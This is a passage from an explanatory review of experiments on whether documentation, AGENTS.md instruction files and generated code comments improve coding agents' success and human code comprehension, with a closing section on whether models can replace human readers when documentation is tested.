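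When Arman and Molybog withheld the code, the agent had to write the complete file from the issue and a description. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.71, an increase unlikely to be due to chance even with 11 files. The quality of the description also mattered, as descriptions from their original prompt scored only 0.21, while those from the prompt they had optimised for rebuilding code scored 0.71. A partly working file earns partial credit, so 0.71 is not the share of issues resolved.

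The benefit disappeared when the code was present. In the comparison of 58 issues, the agent resolved one issue only with the short description and five only without it. The difference is not significant (p = 0.22), but a rough 95% confidence interval for the description's effect runs from 15 percentage points worse to 1 point better. In a smaller test on the web framework Django, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved nine of 15 issues without documentation, eight with a short description and four with a full one. Arman and Molybog think a full description encourages the agent to rewrite a file that needs only a small correction.

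Their positive control doesn't prove that their setup can detect a modest benefit. For the control, they gave the agent notes from related past tasks, which another team had found helpful. The agent resolved 15 of 29 issues with the notes and 14 without them. They treat this one-issue difference as evidence that the setup works, but dismiss a one-issue gain from their own documentation as indistinguishable from zero. On the 58 issues, the same kind of notes lowered the number resolved from 33 to 30.

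### Whether the results conflict

The two sets of results are compatible, because the gain of five issues and the loss of four could both be due to chance, and the experiments tested different kinds of help. Wang and colleagues searched the documentation of the entire repository for passages related to the issue. These passages could lead the agent to code it might otherwise have missed, and it did find the right files more often, by 6% to 11% in relative terms. Arman and Molybog's documentation described a single file, which the agent could open and read for itself.

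The search program may account for some of the gain in SWD-Bench. The paper describes the agent without documentation as retrieving from the code repository. If this means only the agent's ordinary searches, any relevant extra text might have helped, including source code. A fairer control would use the same search program to supply 4,096 tokens of code.

Differences between the models could also matter, because a stronger agent needs less guidance. The paper on SWD-Bench does not name the model that ran SWE-agent in this test. But weaker models don't necessarily benefit from documentation. In another of Arman and Molybog's comparisons, a local Qwen 3.6 model resolved 14 of 43 issues without a description and 11 with one.

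Arman and Molybog compared only the 58 of the benchmark's 99 tasks where the agent produced a usable edit under every condition. Agents with extra text failed to produce an edit slightly more often, so excluding these cases may make the documentation look a little less harmful than it was.

Another experiment fits the idea that documentation helps when the agent can't take in the code. Arman and Molybog had an agent request individual functions without loading the rest of the file. Descriptions made little difference overall, with 17 and 14 successes in 33 runs. The exception was lambdify, one of the larger files, where the agent failed one test on every attempt without a description but succeeded all three times with one. It also used fewer tokens than loading the file would have taken. One file isn't much evidence, but agents regularly face this situation in large repositories.

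### Instruction files for agents

AGENTS.md files are written for agents, so an agent that tests them is not standing in for a human reader. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four models on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from popular repositories that had none. The developers' files raised the average success rate on the first set by 2.4 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.21). Agent-generated files lowered the rate by about 2 points on the first set and by 0.5 points on the second. They also raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%.

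The agents ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost.

Generated files were more useful when the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories. They then raised success by 2.7% on average across three models and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that a generated file mostly repeats what is already in the repository. A team with no documentation may benefit from a generated file, even though the average well-documented project doesn't.

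*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions in 288 scored runs on tasks from three repositories: no context file, the whole file in the prompt, and a set of wiki pages the agent could consult.

| Agent | No file | Whole file | Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is significant, but the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. More runs of the same tasks would help little, because most tasks were so easy or so hard that an agent always passed or always failed.

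In one failed case, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classifies this as a poor design choice that supplying a missing fact would not have prevented. A file that explained the project's approach to tokens might have prevented it, but the real file didn't.

Documentation can also change how an agent works without changing its success rate, and evaluators who record only whether the tests pass would miss this effect. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, so it needs repeating.

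Other evidence on efficiency is mixed. Lulla and colleagues, whose study Khatri summarises, found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagree because tasks that are borderline for one agent are too easy or too hard for another. This is plausible, since six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for only one of the two agents. But Khatri treats the study by Gloaguen and colleagues as a test of Claude agents, when three of its four models came from other developers.

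### What people understand

Models may need little documentation for code they can read, but people read code more slowly and may benefit more from it. *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir et al., 2020) tested 45 participants, 35 of them undergraduates. Each person saw ten Java methods, each with either a developer's summary or a generated one, and answered three questions about each method. A typical question was what would happen if a certain value changed. Four people graded the answers from 1 to 5.

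Answers averaged 3.52 with human summaries and 3.40 with generated ones (p = 0.029). The difference is small, and the p-value probably makes it look more certain than it is, because the test treated 1,100 answers as independent although each participant contributed many of them. Participants took about the same time with either kind of summary.

The generator was a neural network from 2019 that could write "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the", so the result is not evidence about current models. The findings on measurement are more likely to last. Participants also rated each summary's quality, and these ratings had no relationship with how well they answered the questions (a rank correlation of −0.02). The correlations for BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap, were 0.14 and 0.15, so people's opinions of a summary were no better than word overlap at predicting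 whether they would understand the code.

Participants also wrote a missing method for a class. In one version, the class stored a network of connected points in a table called an adjacency matrix, which the generated summaries didn't mention. The matrix was used by 20% of participants given those summaries and 75% of those given human-written ones. The groups were small, but the example shows how an omission can change the code someone writes.

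A later study, *COMCAT* (Grandel, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite ranking. Its system identifies where a comment would help, selects a type of comment and has GPT-3.5 write it. Thirty developers, half of them professionals, worked on short C and C++ programs with either these comments or the original ones.

| Task | Original comments | Generated comments |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 72.4% correct | 86.5% correct |
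| Writing code | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Finding and fixing a bug | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| All tasks | 71.9% | 83.9% |

The differences are significant for questions and for all tasks combined, but not for writing code (p = 0.097). The newer language model is one likely reason for the change since 2020. Another is that the system adds comments throughout the code, whereas developers comment sparsely, so the gain may come as much from more comments as from better ones.

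Grandel and colleagues suggest that the generated comments didn't help with bugs because they describe what the code does, while someone looking for a bug needs to know what it should do. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) describes an experiment that addresses this. The researchers generated the comments before inserting the bugs, so that a contradiction between comment and code could lead a participant to the fault. This is a reasonable test of comments written while the code still worked, but it would overstate the value of comments a model writes for code that is already broken.

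That design also includes a condition where the code has no comments, which the studies by Stapleton and Grandel lack. Without this condition, an experiment can show which of two texts is better but not whether either helps more than having no comments. Kaufman and Murali included it in their experiment on assertions, where the explanations did not improve people's judgments overall.

### Using a model in place of a person

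None of these experiments gave people and models the same documentation and questions, so nobody knows how closely their results would match. The available evidence suggests that this depends on what information the model has access to.

A model that can read the code is probably a poor substitute for a maintainer in testing documentation. The developers in the study by Grandel and colleagues could see the code, and better comments still raised their scores by 12 percentage points. In *Code-QA-Bench*, documentation raised the models' scores by less than 0.01 when the code contained the answer. The models could search a large repository quickly and had up to 60 turns to do it, so documentation that saves a person an hour of reading may make no difference to a model's score.

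A model without the code is closer to someone using an API reference, who also has to rely on the text. If a capable model can't work out from the documentation what happens when the input is invalid, that information is probably missing or hard to find. A correct answer is weaker evidence that people could find the information, because the model may be relying on memory or general knowledge. Evaluators therefore need the same controls as in the rebuilding tests.

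Testing documentation with models is also a poor way to judge its presentation. In SWD-Bench, a search program selects the relevant passages, so the model never has to find the right page, skim it or decide when to stop reading. A badly organised manual could score well as long as each passage contained the right words. Measuring how hard a manual is to navigate requires human readers, along with a record of how long they take and how often they confidently reach a wrong answer.

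A small trial could show whether a model can replace human readers for a particular purpose. For parse_port, an evaluator could hide the code and ask what happens with "0", "70000" and "kumquat", giving some readers no docstring and others one of the three. A few dozen developers and a model would answer the same questions for a sample of similar functions. If the same docstrings mislead the developers and the model, the evaluator could use the model for the thousands of functions that nobody has time to test with people.
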